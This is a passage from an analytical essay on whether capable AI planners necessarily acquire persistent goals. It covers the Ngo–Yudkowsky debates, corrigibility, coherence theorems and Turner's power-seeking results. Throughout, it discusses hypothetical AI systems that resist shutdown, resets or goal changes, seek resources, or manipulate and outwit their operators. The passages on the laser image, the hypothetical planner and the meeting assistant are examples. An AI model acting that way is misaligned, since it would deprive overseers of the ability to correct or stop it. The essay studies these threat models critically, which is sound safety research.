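Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth would probably object to separating these meanings. On their view, a plan that works, the reasoning that finds it, behaviour that keeps reaching a target and choices that are consistent with each other are aspects of one structure. If so, someone who moves from one to another is still discussing the same thing. A physicist can similarly move from the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules, because in an ordinary gas each determines the other.

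In the 2021 conversation, Soares compared a good plan to a laser beam, in which all the photons move in step. In a bad plan, he said, the parts work against each other, for example when one part trades away oranges that a later part will need. A plan avoids such conflicts to the extent that it behaves as if a consistent preference governed it, and he called the two properties "two sides of the same coin". In his 2023 post, he used the same phrase for being able to complete long tasks and having wants, and said that the connection seemed to him almost tautological. The world is full of surprises, and to complete a long task, a system has to return to its target after each one.

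The laser image also explains why defenders expect trouble when people intervene. To hit a distant target, a laser system has to refocus in fog and redirect the beam when mirrors are in the way. Switching the AI off is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. The operators want the AI to overcome every kind of interference except their own. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that the kind of thinking that finds a clever solution to a technical problem also finds ways around the programmers' constraints. In this field, "corrigibility" means an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "anti-natural" because they think it conflicts with the machinery that makes an AI capable.

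If this view is right, it supplies several of the bridging premises at once, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that it is right, just as physicists needed evidence and theory to connect temperature with the motion of molecules. Soares can define "wants" so that any system that completes long tasks has wants, but that wouldn't establish whether the system will also resist being switched off. The defenders also don't claim that the connection always holds. Yudkowsky repeatedly said "by default", and Soares agreed that someone who really understood minds could build one whose plans always fail along a chosen dimension. Their claim is therefore about the systems that people are likely to build, so evidence from actual systems bears on it.

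Even if the meanings do form one structure, that structure has no particular target. Soares wrote in 2021 that the theorems suggesting a successful plan must be like a laser do not determine where the laser points. In a 2023 post, he presented the idea that an AI will pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue as a second claim, and gave even less argument for it. So a reader could accept the one-structure view and still reject step 6, as well as the part of step 5 that says what the goals are about.

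Ngo had a more basic doubt, which Shah and Yudkowsky reprint. He wasn't sure that "consequentialism", as Yudkowsky used it, was precise enough to base predictions on. When Yudkowsky repeatedly said that things followed from it, Ngo felt much as he would if George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. Since Yudkowsky found the full idea so hard to convey, Ngo asked for impressive advance predictions based on it. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared the idea to probability theory or calculus, which people don't judge by whether they were used to predict a new planet, and said that Ngo should ask how we know that real systems come close to the abstraction.

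Christiano's objection suggests one way to test whether reasoning about outcomes and pursuing them are one structure. Researchers could ask the same system for X and then for Y, and see whether it fully switches to Y or continues to pursue something else under both requests. If the two are one structure, systems should become harder to redirect as they get better at long tasks. If they can exist separately, a system could become very good at long tasks and still do whatever it was last asked to do.

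## The view that reasoning about outcomes can be separated from pursuing them

Richard Ngo thinks a system might be excellent at working out what would bring about a result and still have no goals that persist from one task to the next. He accepts step 2 of the six-step argument, that AI doing hard tasks will reason about results, but doubts step 3, that it will therefore steer toward the same outcomes across situations.

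Someone who asks whether an AI "is consequentialist" may be asking whether a system can reason about outcomes without pursuing any of its own, whether training will produce such a system before it produces a dangerous one, or whether the system will stay that way once people use it. Yudkowsky mostly agrees with Ngo that a system could reason about outcomes without pursuing them, so examples of harmless planners do little to settle their dispute. They disagree about what training will produce first and how safe it will remain once people use it.

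### What evolution trained humans to do

In humans, understanding the world and pursuing large aims in it usually go together. In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo attributed this to how humans evolved. Our ancestors spent their days trying to survive, in groups that rewarded people for gaining power. Their genes also couldn't pass on what they had learned, so each child had to learn it from scratch. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck and thought it had made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky agreed.

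Unlike human evolution, training a network to prove theorems doesn't reward it for staying alive or gaining status in a tribe. Ngo argued that evolution had done very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at gaining power. He concluded that a machine as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted this as literally true, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate the gap between them.

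Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He added that he would be much less optimistic if language models had only learned to reason after training in complex environments where they had to act. Models learned a good deal from predicting text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward them for getting results. This weakens his contrast between evolution and AI training but doesn't remove it, because a reward for code that passes its tests is very different from a reward for surviving and gaining power.

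Ngo also thought that AI might lack abilities that its training never required. He imagined a system that learns to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might analyse the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because it had never needed a long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. If abilities extend this far beyond training, developers can't assume that a model lacks an ability just because its training didn't require it.

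Later Ngo asked how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If the answer is "very little", training should mostly improve its engineering. Yudkowsky replied that no human ancestor had more children because of nuclear power plants, but humans can build them. Ngo thought humans had gained this ability only because of the genomic bottleneck.

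Yudkowsky's example is a good reason to expect abilities to spread beyond the tasks that produced them. But step 3 is about what a system does with its abilities. An AI might learn enough about people to manipulate them, yet never do so unless it had a reason to.

### A planner for situations it is not in

Ngo's clearest example of the separation is an imaginary planner. Someone describes a situation and a goal, and the planner prints a plan that leads from one to the other. The situation could be made up, such as a flood in a town that doesn't exist, with the goal of getting everyone out. Finding a plan that would work if the town existed takes reasoning about consequences, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. A novelist does much the same when she works out how her characters could rob a bank.

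Ngo contrasted this planner with a system that chooses what to print for the effects that printing it will have. He described the planner as "doing consequentialist reasoning without itself being a consequentialist". A consequentialist, in his sense, must also use its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals.

Despite his remark about a single line of code, Yudkowsky conceded that the idea of such a planner was coherent and that it would be noticeably less dangerous than the alternative, though still dangerous. But he doubted that training would produce it. Developers could reward a system for plans about hypothetical situations and get one that cared about more than hypothetical situations, just as natural selection favored reproduction but produced humans who want many other things. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined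 situation might do the same to the real people who read it.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the planner becomes the dangerous system people were worried about if someone describes the real world to it and calls it hypothetical. Nothing inside the planner has changed, and it hasn't acquired any drive or "caring", so he concluded that the danger was already in the structure of planning. Soares expected readers to object that printing a plan still differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but thought a system so close to the dangerous one would probably share many of its dangers.

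He is right that the planner's safety depends on what people type into it. If someone enters a description of the real world and a badly chosen goal, they may get a catastrophic plan. But the goal is still the user's, and the planner will plan just as effectively for the opposite goal if the next user enters it. The example therefore supports step 1, the claim that the danger is in the plan, and leaves step 3 open.

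Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to think about this too little to ever finish the thought. Ngo suggested limiting the system to short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is short, safe and useless. He was worried about how much a system would have to understand to find a plan that people couldn't.

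Percentages of time seem a poor measure of safety, since a single manipulative sentence may be enough to cause harm. However, Yudkowsky's answer assumes that the planner has some reason to think about its operators. It would have one if its training rewarded plans that people approve of, or if the operators stood in the way of the goal. A planner that scores designs only by whether the machine would work has no such reason, although it may still output a design that accidentally kills people.

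Rohin Shah argued for separation in another way in his later conversation with Yudkowsky. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, if made much more intelligent, would really be unable to write a plan to help an alien civilization improve its world while leaving the aliens free to correct the plan. Soares said he could write such a plan but wouldn't be motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger depends on the planner having bad motives, and asked why a planner without them should be impossible. Soares agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if people had a powerful optimizer that only produced correctable plans for given goals. He thought the hard part was aiming a powerful optimizer at anything in particular.

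### Google Maps and general intelligence

Shah had also argued for the separation in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents. He said that the ability to plan does not imply goal-directedness. His example was Google Maps, which finds routes to where people want to go but doesn't try to acquire resources or protect itself. A more capable AI might similarly find plans that achieve what people want when people carry them out.

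Kosoy thought Google Maps was the wrong comparison, because it plans entirely within a model of the world that its makers gave it. Her argument was about generally intelligent systems, which start out knowing little and build their own sophisticated models of the world. Any such model will imply that resources and survival are useful. She also doubted that people could stay safe without generally intelligent AI, because she thought they would need it to build a reliable defence against hostile AI.

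In her reply, she explains why Google Maps is safe. Bribing an official to close a road to other traffic might get a driver home sooner, but Google Maps can't suggest this because its model includes only roads and traffic. A general planner's model also includes officials and bribes, so a request for the fastest possible journey could produce a much worse plan. General intelligence therefore makes careless requests more dangerous. But it doesn't follow that the planner will seek resources when nobody has asked for anything that needs them, just as knowing which drugs would kill a customer gives a pharmacist no reason to use them.

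Kosoy also thought it made little difference whether a person or the AI carries out the plan. A person who follows a plan without understanding it is only an extension of the AI, and people who do understand it can review it and then let the AI carry it out. This is fair, but the review then protects people, because an AI that waits for it gives them the chance to say no. Shah later argued that people would carry out a plan that causes extinction only if it were too complicated for them to see where it leads, so printing plans instead of executing them should raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement, because he thought any plans powerful enough to save the world would also be powerful enough to destroy it.

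### The first system that can do each task

John Wentworth's argument about plans for curing cancer, which Raemon reported in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, would have the same form if the task were winning at chess. In a comment on the post, Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" with each of these in turn:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
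- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November 2026
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The argument clearly fails for chess, because chess programs already beat grandmasters without acquiring power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it worked for taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form in each case, so something else is needed to show where the danger begins between playing chess and taking over the galaxy.

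He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be, and he hoped that the first one able to do something important enough to make the world safe would not be very agentic. If that hope is right and people can use this system in time, it is irrelevant how a much more powerful system would do the same task.

Several commenters missed this point. One said that even chess is an unsafe task to give an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which might drug the grandmaster or put armour around its servers. Another said that a person told to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rather than study the game, and that a general AI might take similar shortcuts. Ngo answered that a highly intelligent and agentic AI would probably do undesirable things whatever task it had. This is very little evidence about whether the first system to manage a given task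 will be agentic.

Another commenter imagined an oracle that advises a chess player to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about an affair there and tries to lose gracefully. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do tasks better, but argued that if a less agentic system can do a task very well, selecting for that level of performance need not produce a highly agentic one. His answer is convincing for chess, where an ordinary program already wins easily. But for a company with strong competitors, there may be no level of performance that is good enough, and its owners may keep selecting for whatever wins.

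Another commenter suggested that where the danger starts depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, while founding a company is hard and involves the real world throughout. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should start there rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky.

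Another commenter explained that isolation matters because the makers of a chess program can state its goal exactly and restrict its output to legal moves. People can do the same for proofs, but nobody can list the permitted moves in business. This is a good reason to trust chess programs more than business plans, though it concerns how well people can specify and check the work. A system could be hard to check even if it pursued nothing from one job to the next.

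One reply did try to explain how a hard task might make a system dangerous. An algorithm that is very good at trading stocks might be enough to found a billion-dollar company. But if the company has to sell a real product in a competitive industry, its AI must outwit people, and then it isn't a big step to realizing that it could outwit its creators. This is a plausible account of what the AI could do, but the reply doesn't explain where the AI's motive would come from. A lawyer who outwits the other side could presumably also outwit her client, but she would need a motive to do so.

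Soares thought that nobody could write out a complete plan for a hard task in advance, so he listed what an oracle could output instead. It might report that it had found no plan or had run out of memory and time, which would be useless. It might give a plan that includes running some other reasoning system while the work goes on. Or it might require a stream of observations and recommend one action at a time, for reasons its users can't see. In the last two cases, people still have to align whatever does the reasoning, even if it is called an oracle.

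Readers tested this on chess by asking whether a book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, long the world's strongest player. One reader hoped to fill the book with lines of play in which Carlsen's replies are nearly forced. Another calculated that if each move in a 40-move line were 98% certain, the whole line would occur only about 45% of the time, and the first reader gave up on the idea. Soares accepted that some plans can be compressed without including a full reasoner, and that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer. But he knew of no act that easy that would make the world safe.

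If Soares is right, hard tasks need a system that keeps reacting to events until the work is done, so the system must be goal-directed within each task. But the later steps of the argument also require the system to pursue the same ends in its next task, and he hasn't shown that it will.

### What would count as less agentic?

Ngo explained his hope by comparing AI with humans, who took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because their intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. He hoped that AI would instead be much better at science than at taking over the world, and said that this was close to what he meant by being less agentic. One reader objected that humans may not have cared much about the Riemann hypothesis, so a fair comparison would need an alternative history in which proving it was humanity's main goal.

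Ngo's definition also mixes ability with aim. A system could be very good at strategy but use that skill only when asked, or it could pursue one end stubbornly but be bad at strategy. Step 3 is about the stubborn pursuit of an end. Being better at science than at seizing power is only a temporary protection, because a system may eventually become good enough to take over even if that remains its weakest skill. Ngo accepted this, but he was arguing about the first systems able to do important work.

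In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that part of what distinguished the systems he feared was their ability to learn entirely new domains, as humans did when they learned to fly into space. He said an AI could instead design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized abilities and no general ability to learn. But he didn't expect such an AI by default, and he didn't know how to build one.

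Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did very well. Yudkowsky thought this might be a crux. If the two problems were alike, people could perhaps use a successor to AlphaFold to design nanomachines as safely as they had used AlphaFold 2.

He also suspected that optimists avoid examples because examples would expose the problem. In his view, they imagine their helpful AI supplying recipes for nanofactories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah replied with specific proposals. An AI might label the parts of another network in terms people can understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Shah thought that AI could do such work without being very general or consequentialist.

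Yudkowsky said he had thought of similar ideas. He expected them to give people stronger evidence that their AI systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop the systems. His objection here was that separating reasoning about outcomes from pursuing them would not help enough, and someone could accept that objection while agreeing with Ngo that the two can be separated.

### Goals that come from the prompt

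A later essay, *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, argues for the separation using the kind of AI people now build. It begins with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and push it. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps away, we expect it to walk six steps rather than stop after three and paw at the air. Saying that the rat has a goal helps us predict this. The essay calls the rat internally coherent because its parts work together toward one end in a given setting, and behaviourally flexible to the extent that it can get round obstacles.

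According to the essay, training gives language models both properties. For example, an assistant whose code fails to run tries something else. But a system can have both properties without having the same goal in every setting. Two well-known stories of AI takeover, one about AI that pretends to share our goals and one about AI whose goal is reward, also require what the essay calls "Consequentialist Planning". The system must develop preferences about what happens after the current training episode, keep them from one episode to the next, and choose its outputs to satisfy them. In the terms used here, it must have lasting outcome preferences and use consequentialist reasoning to pursue them.

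Suppose you ask an assistant to make sure that you get to a meeting next Thursday. It sets reminders and schedules the meeting for a time when you will be awake. In another session, it investigates a scientific question. It plans for an outcome in both cases, and the meeting is due days after the conversation ends. Only a rule such as "do what the user asks, helpfully and honestly" has to stay the same between sessions. The outcomes come from the prompts and don't have to be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

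The essay also considers a reply that Yudkowsky could make. If an AI follows instructions reliably, some mechanism inside it must select outputs by a stable standard, and if its work is useful, that standard must take account of effects on the world. The AI would therefore have stable preferences about the world. The essay accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because a stable standard can select different outcomes for different users. A translator, for example, applies the same standard to every text but has no lasting wish for what any of them says to come true.

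This is a stronger case than the hypothetical planner, because the assistant works on real problems and may carry out its own plans. It shows that a useful system could satisfy step 3 within a task but not across tasks. It can't rule out that training will also produce lasting preferences.

### Whether the separation survives use

An AI given a goal in a prompt might try to preserve that goal. For example, an assistant that has to get a user to a meeting on Thursday has some reason to prevent a reset on Wednesday, because the reset might make it forget the task. The essay accepts that keeping its current preferences would help such a system, but doubts that this determines what the system will do. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but will usually decide against it after considering everything else they care about. Protection against an AI resisting resets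 therefore depends on what else the AI gives weight to, and probably matters more in long tasks, where people have more chances to interrupt.

Human behavior suggests that planning well doesn't require a fixed goal. A commenter on Raemon's post observed that someone who decides to clean the kitchen for five minutes acts much like a machine for making kitchens clean. A person looking for a new job, however, may want something quite different by the time they find one. People are very good at finding ways to get what they want, even though what they want keeps changing. An AI's goals might also change as it works, but this would be reassuring only if people could influence how they changed.

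Users can also supply the persistence themselves. Ngo rejected a summary of his view in which people would carry out only the good plans, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use even narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. Someone could give Ngo's planner a permanent goal, keep updating it on the state of the world and have another program carry out its output. The combined system would then keep pursuing the goal despite obstacles, with no change inside the planner. If the planner has no preferences of its own, its owner can still change the goal or stop the updates, but a planner that had come to want the outcome would have a reason to prevent both.

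## The dispute over whether coherence theorems imply goals

If a planner can stay free of goals no matter how capable it becomes, its owner can keep redirecting it. Some people who worry about AI have thought that coherence theorems rule out such a planner. They reasoned that an agent that makes inconsistent choices will needlessly lose things it values, and that people couldn't expect to catch a superintelligence doing so. They concluded that a superintelligence would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and that it would be a disaster if its utility function were even slightly wrong.

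In 2018 Rohin Shah accepted that a superintelligence would look like an expected utility maximizer but denied that this implies anything about danger. He pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, even a robot's twitching on the floor. Step 4 of the six-step argument holds that one utility function will describe a capable system's choices. Shah disputed the further inference that a system we can describe in this way must have goals.

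### Three cents a round

Suppose Dana prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent each time to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple and a dollar, and a trader offers her three swaps.

| Swap | Dana gives | Dana gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1 cent | Cherry | $0.99 |
| 2 | Cherry and 1 cent | Banana | $0.98 |
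| 3 | Banana and 1 cent | Apple | $0.97 |

Dana has her apple back and is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds she has one cent left. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign apples a higher number than bananas, bananas a higher number than cherries, and cherries a higher number than apples.

Whether Dana has made a mistake depends on what she wants. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. Shah made a similar point to his colleague Daniel Filan, who thought a coherent agent couldn't agree to hand over limitless money for nothing. Shah replied that he might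 do so because he valued the other person's happiness or trusted them to spend the money better than he would.

So the money pump counts against Dana only if we already know that she values the last apple no more than the first, that she didn't enjoy the trading, and that she would rather have the three cents.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, deals with choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry. The theorem has four axioms:

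- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
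- Independence: an agent that prefers L to M also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N with the same odds.

The introductory text *Transitivity and completeness* illustrates completeness with ice cream. Someone with complete preferences must prefer strawberry to chocolate, prefer chocolate to strawberry, or be indifferent between them, so they can't have no view.

Suppose lottery L gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and lottery M gives the same outcomes with probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* such that it likes L at least as much as M exactly when

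p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ).

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which we can choose freely, as with temperature scales.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose Dana now ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries. We can set u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0, then ask her what chance of getting an apple, with a cherry otherwise, would be exactly as good as a banana. If she says 70%, then u(banana) = 0.7. She would therefore rather have a banana than toss a coin for an apple or a cherry, since the coin toss is worth only 0.5.

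Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a list of the agent's choices between them would need 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but ten numbers are enough to describe every choice among them. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers, and Shah thinks the danger from AI depends almost entirely on which outcomes do.

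He also imagined a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. The axioms about gambles would then be irrelevant, and the theorem would require little more than transitivity, which means that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An argument that AI is dangerous should presumably still work in such a world, but hardly anyone would try to infer human extinction from transitive preferences.

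### A utility function for any behaviour

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation. A history, *h*, is everything the agent has done and observed so far. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the highest utility possible.

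Take a robot that twitches its left or right arm at each of two steps. Suppose its policy is to twitch left first, and then to twitch right whatever it did before. There are four things it could do:

| Actions | Utility at step 1 | Utility at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, then left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

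The robot's policy produces "left, then right", which has the highest total. If its policy had been to twitch right and then left, we could have written another function that gave 2 to that sequence. The robot has eight possible non-random policies, and each maximizes a utility function made in this way. The same method works for a chess program or a person.

One reader worried that a twitching robot might still be dangerous, because it could acquire resources so that it never broke down and stopped twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But his robot could be a random number generator connected to some motors, which isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down at noon, the utility function we construct for it assigns a utility of 1 to breaking down at noon.

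Shah added that such a robot could even be intelligent in a sense, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what its motors do. He agreed that nobody would build it, but said this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem.

The construction also shows that a slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic. If a function gives each history a 1 or a 0, and it wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the result is a stubbed toe. Catastrophe is a plausible result if the function leaves out something important, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality.

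The construction needs a small repair if an action can end the process. Suppose a policy is to switch the robot off at the first of three steps, or to twitch at the remaining steps if it is still on. Switching off gets a utility of 1 and ends the process. Staying on and then twitching gets 0 at the first step and 1 at each of the next two, for a total of 2, so the policy no longer maximizes the function. A researcher whose paper had used a similar construction pointed out that giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy fixes this. Staying on then gets 0 in total, so switching off maximizes the function.

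### Snapshots and histories

Shah's construction requires assigning utility to whole histories. Many arguments about AI tacitly assign it to states, which are snapshots of the world at one time. If only states count, Dana's last apple is the same as her first, and she has simply lost three cents. But if histories count, she might prefer having an apple after three swaps to having one after none. In a paper that Shah read after writing his post, the philosopher James Dreier had similarly argued that no behaviour could reveal circular preferences, because the banana that Dana gives up is never quite the same option as the banana she accepted a minute earlier. Dreier's solution is to ask Dana whether one banana is as good as the other. If she says yes, her preferences are inconsistent.

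Snapshots are too restrictive for many purposes. They can't distinguish a repaid debt from one that never existed, unless the difference left a trace. Histories are so flexible that they exclude nothing. One commenter pointed out that there are many options between the two. An AI might care about how many days a museum stays open over the next century, which isn't a fact about any single moment. It would still have a use for money and continued operation. The usual argument about resources starts to fail when the AI cares more about its immediate actions than about anything they lead to.

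Alex Turner, who studies mathematically when agents seek power, found that the choice between states and histories makes a large difference to instrumental convergence. In a simple example, a robot has two buttons, one that turns on a red lamp and one that turns on a blue lamp. Before it presses one, it can let someone disconnect the buttons or refuse. The world can end up with the red lamp on, the blue lamp on or neither. If we assign a random utility to each of these states, each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot will refuse two times out of three. With 99 buttons and 99 lamps, it will refuse 99 times out of 100. Turner's theorems generalize this by showing that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will tend to keep its options open.

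Now suppose the utilities attach to histories of actions and observations. With two buttons there are four histories, because the robot can press either button with the wires connected or disconnected. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot refuses only half the time. With 99 buttons there are 99 histories with the wires connected and 99 with them disconnected, so it still refuses half the time. Staying connected gives the robot more influence over the lamps, but a random preference over histories is as likely to favour pressing a disconnected button as a connected one. Turner showed that instrumental convergence disappears for generic utility functions of this kind.

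Neither result settles what goals real machines will have, because developers don't choose utility functions at random. Turner acknowledged this about his theorems on states, though he thought they still revealed a lot about the underlying pressures. An earlier formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares doesn't use random utilities, but its conclusion that an agent will take resources from humans depends on assuming that more resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility. This assumption is false for the twitching robot.

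We also need to know what the states in a utility function describe. One commenter on Shah's argument observed that superhuman chess programs have never tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power, presumably because they rank only positions on a chessboard. Another commenter imagined how it could happen anyway. A program that explores many moves early in the game might fill the computer's memory, and the operating system might then shut down other programs, freeing memory that would help the chess program win. Training could reinforce this behavior even if the chess program had no representation of other programs. That would be pseudoconsequentialism, and we couldn't predict it from a utility function over chess positions.

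### From weak goals to strong ones

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Shah's argument and agreed with it, but doubted that it refuted Yudkowsky. She read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for such agents. Shah thought it hardly mattered whether anyone had meant to claim more than that, because readers came to believe that the theorems imply goals.

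Kosoy conceded that even the claim she attributed to Yudkowsky is empty without further constraints on the utility function. She concluded that the theorem's assumptions aren't good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour, and wanted researchers to look for better ones.

Grace objected that Shah had asked what coherence logically implies, when people forecasting what AI will be like need to know what coherence makes more probable. Pressure toward coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without making any kind impossible.

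She also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. Two couples sitting in parked cars may look the same from outside, though one couple is happy to stay there and the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect the quarrelling couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. A twitching robot may similarly have conflicting preferences, even though someone could invent a utility function that its twitches maximize. If it can notice the conflict and do something about it, its behaviour will change.

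Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, then it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and a competitor without the fault may replace it.

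Grace guessed that an agent that became more coherent would usually become more goal-directed too. In her example, an agent has no settled view of what a red ball is worth when the price is between ten and fifteen blue balls. As it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a value of about twelve. It is very unlikely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to carry out one particular series of twitches. It will pursue roughly what it pursued before, but more forcefully, because it will waste less effort. She compared an incoherent agent to a company that keeps rotating among three chief executives with different plans and wastes much of its effort starting and stopping projects.

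Grace didn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still violate the independence axiom in a famous pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Preferring the certain million requires that

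0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse. People often stick to both answers.

One commenter noted that an agent under this pressure might find it easier to avoid the particular trades that lose it money than to reorganize all its preferences. Dana, for example, could refuse to deal with fruit traders. Grace herself wasn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Dana would have to give up one of her three preferences, and they don't determine which one.

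Shah largely agreed with Grace that an agent that weakly has goals may well come to have them strongly, though neither knew how powerful the effect is. He objected to an earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has at least weak goals". He doubted that GPT-3 cared about anything, and thought the same might be true of a superintelligent expert system. Grace suggested that he replace "imply" with "entail" in his title, since "imply" can mean "make likely" in ordinary speech, and the title now uses "entail". AI Impacts, which published Grace's article, gave a similar summary in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), writing that advanced AI doesn't have to be goal-directed, but that an AI that is slightly goal-directed to begin with faces some pressure to become more so.

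This means that coherence strengthens goals a system already has, and that the outcome depends mostly on whatever gives the system its first goals. The scope of those goals also matters. An assistant that cares only about the task in its prompt could become perfectly coherent within each task and still have no goals that carry over from one task to the next.

### Health points

Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on Grace's article. Grace relies on a difference between an agent's real preferences and what its behaviour suggests, but her only explanation of a real preference, in a footnote, is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, which is itself a fact about behaviour. Ngo thought nobody knew what it meant, for a real machine, to say that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, though he didn't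 think the claim was false.

He compared utility to health points in video games. A character dies when their health points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, and a doctor wouldn't learn much about the human body from the theorems.

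Daniel Kokotajlo replied that health points could be very useful. He said it would be a great advance in medicine if someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each a number that reaches zero at death and that similar injuries reduce by similar amounts, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that health points might help with deciding whom to treat, but he was worried about doctors who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. To build a liver, they need to know about cells and metabolism. Similarly, he thought that people who want to understand an AI's goals need to study its concepts and something like its instincts and desires, and that talk of utility had discouraged them from doing so.

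Adam Shimi thought the problem was that people treat every utility function as equally meaningful. He hoped to find restrictions, based on how minds work, that would leave only the functions that resemble goals. Ngo reminded him that a generation of AI researchers had tried and failed badly to translate the concepts inside minds into formal mathematics.

Ngo's comparison is a good reason not to treat the utility function as a part inside a machine. It is a weaker objection to using one to forecast behaviour. Economists predict what shoppers will buy without knowing anything about their neurons, and a rough ranking of the outcomes an AI tends to bring about might be enough to justify worry.

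### Agents that have no view

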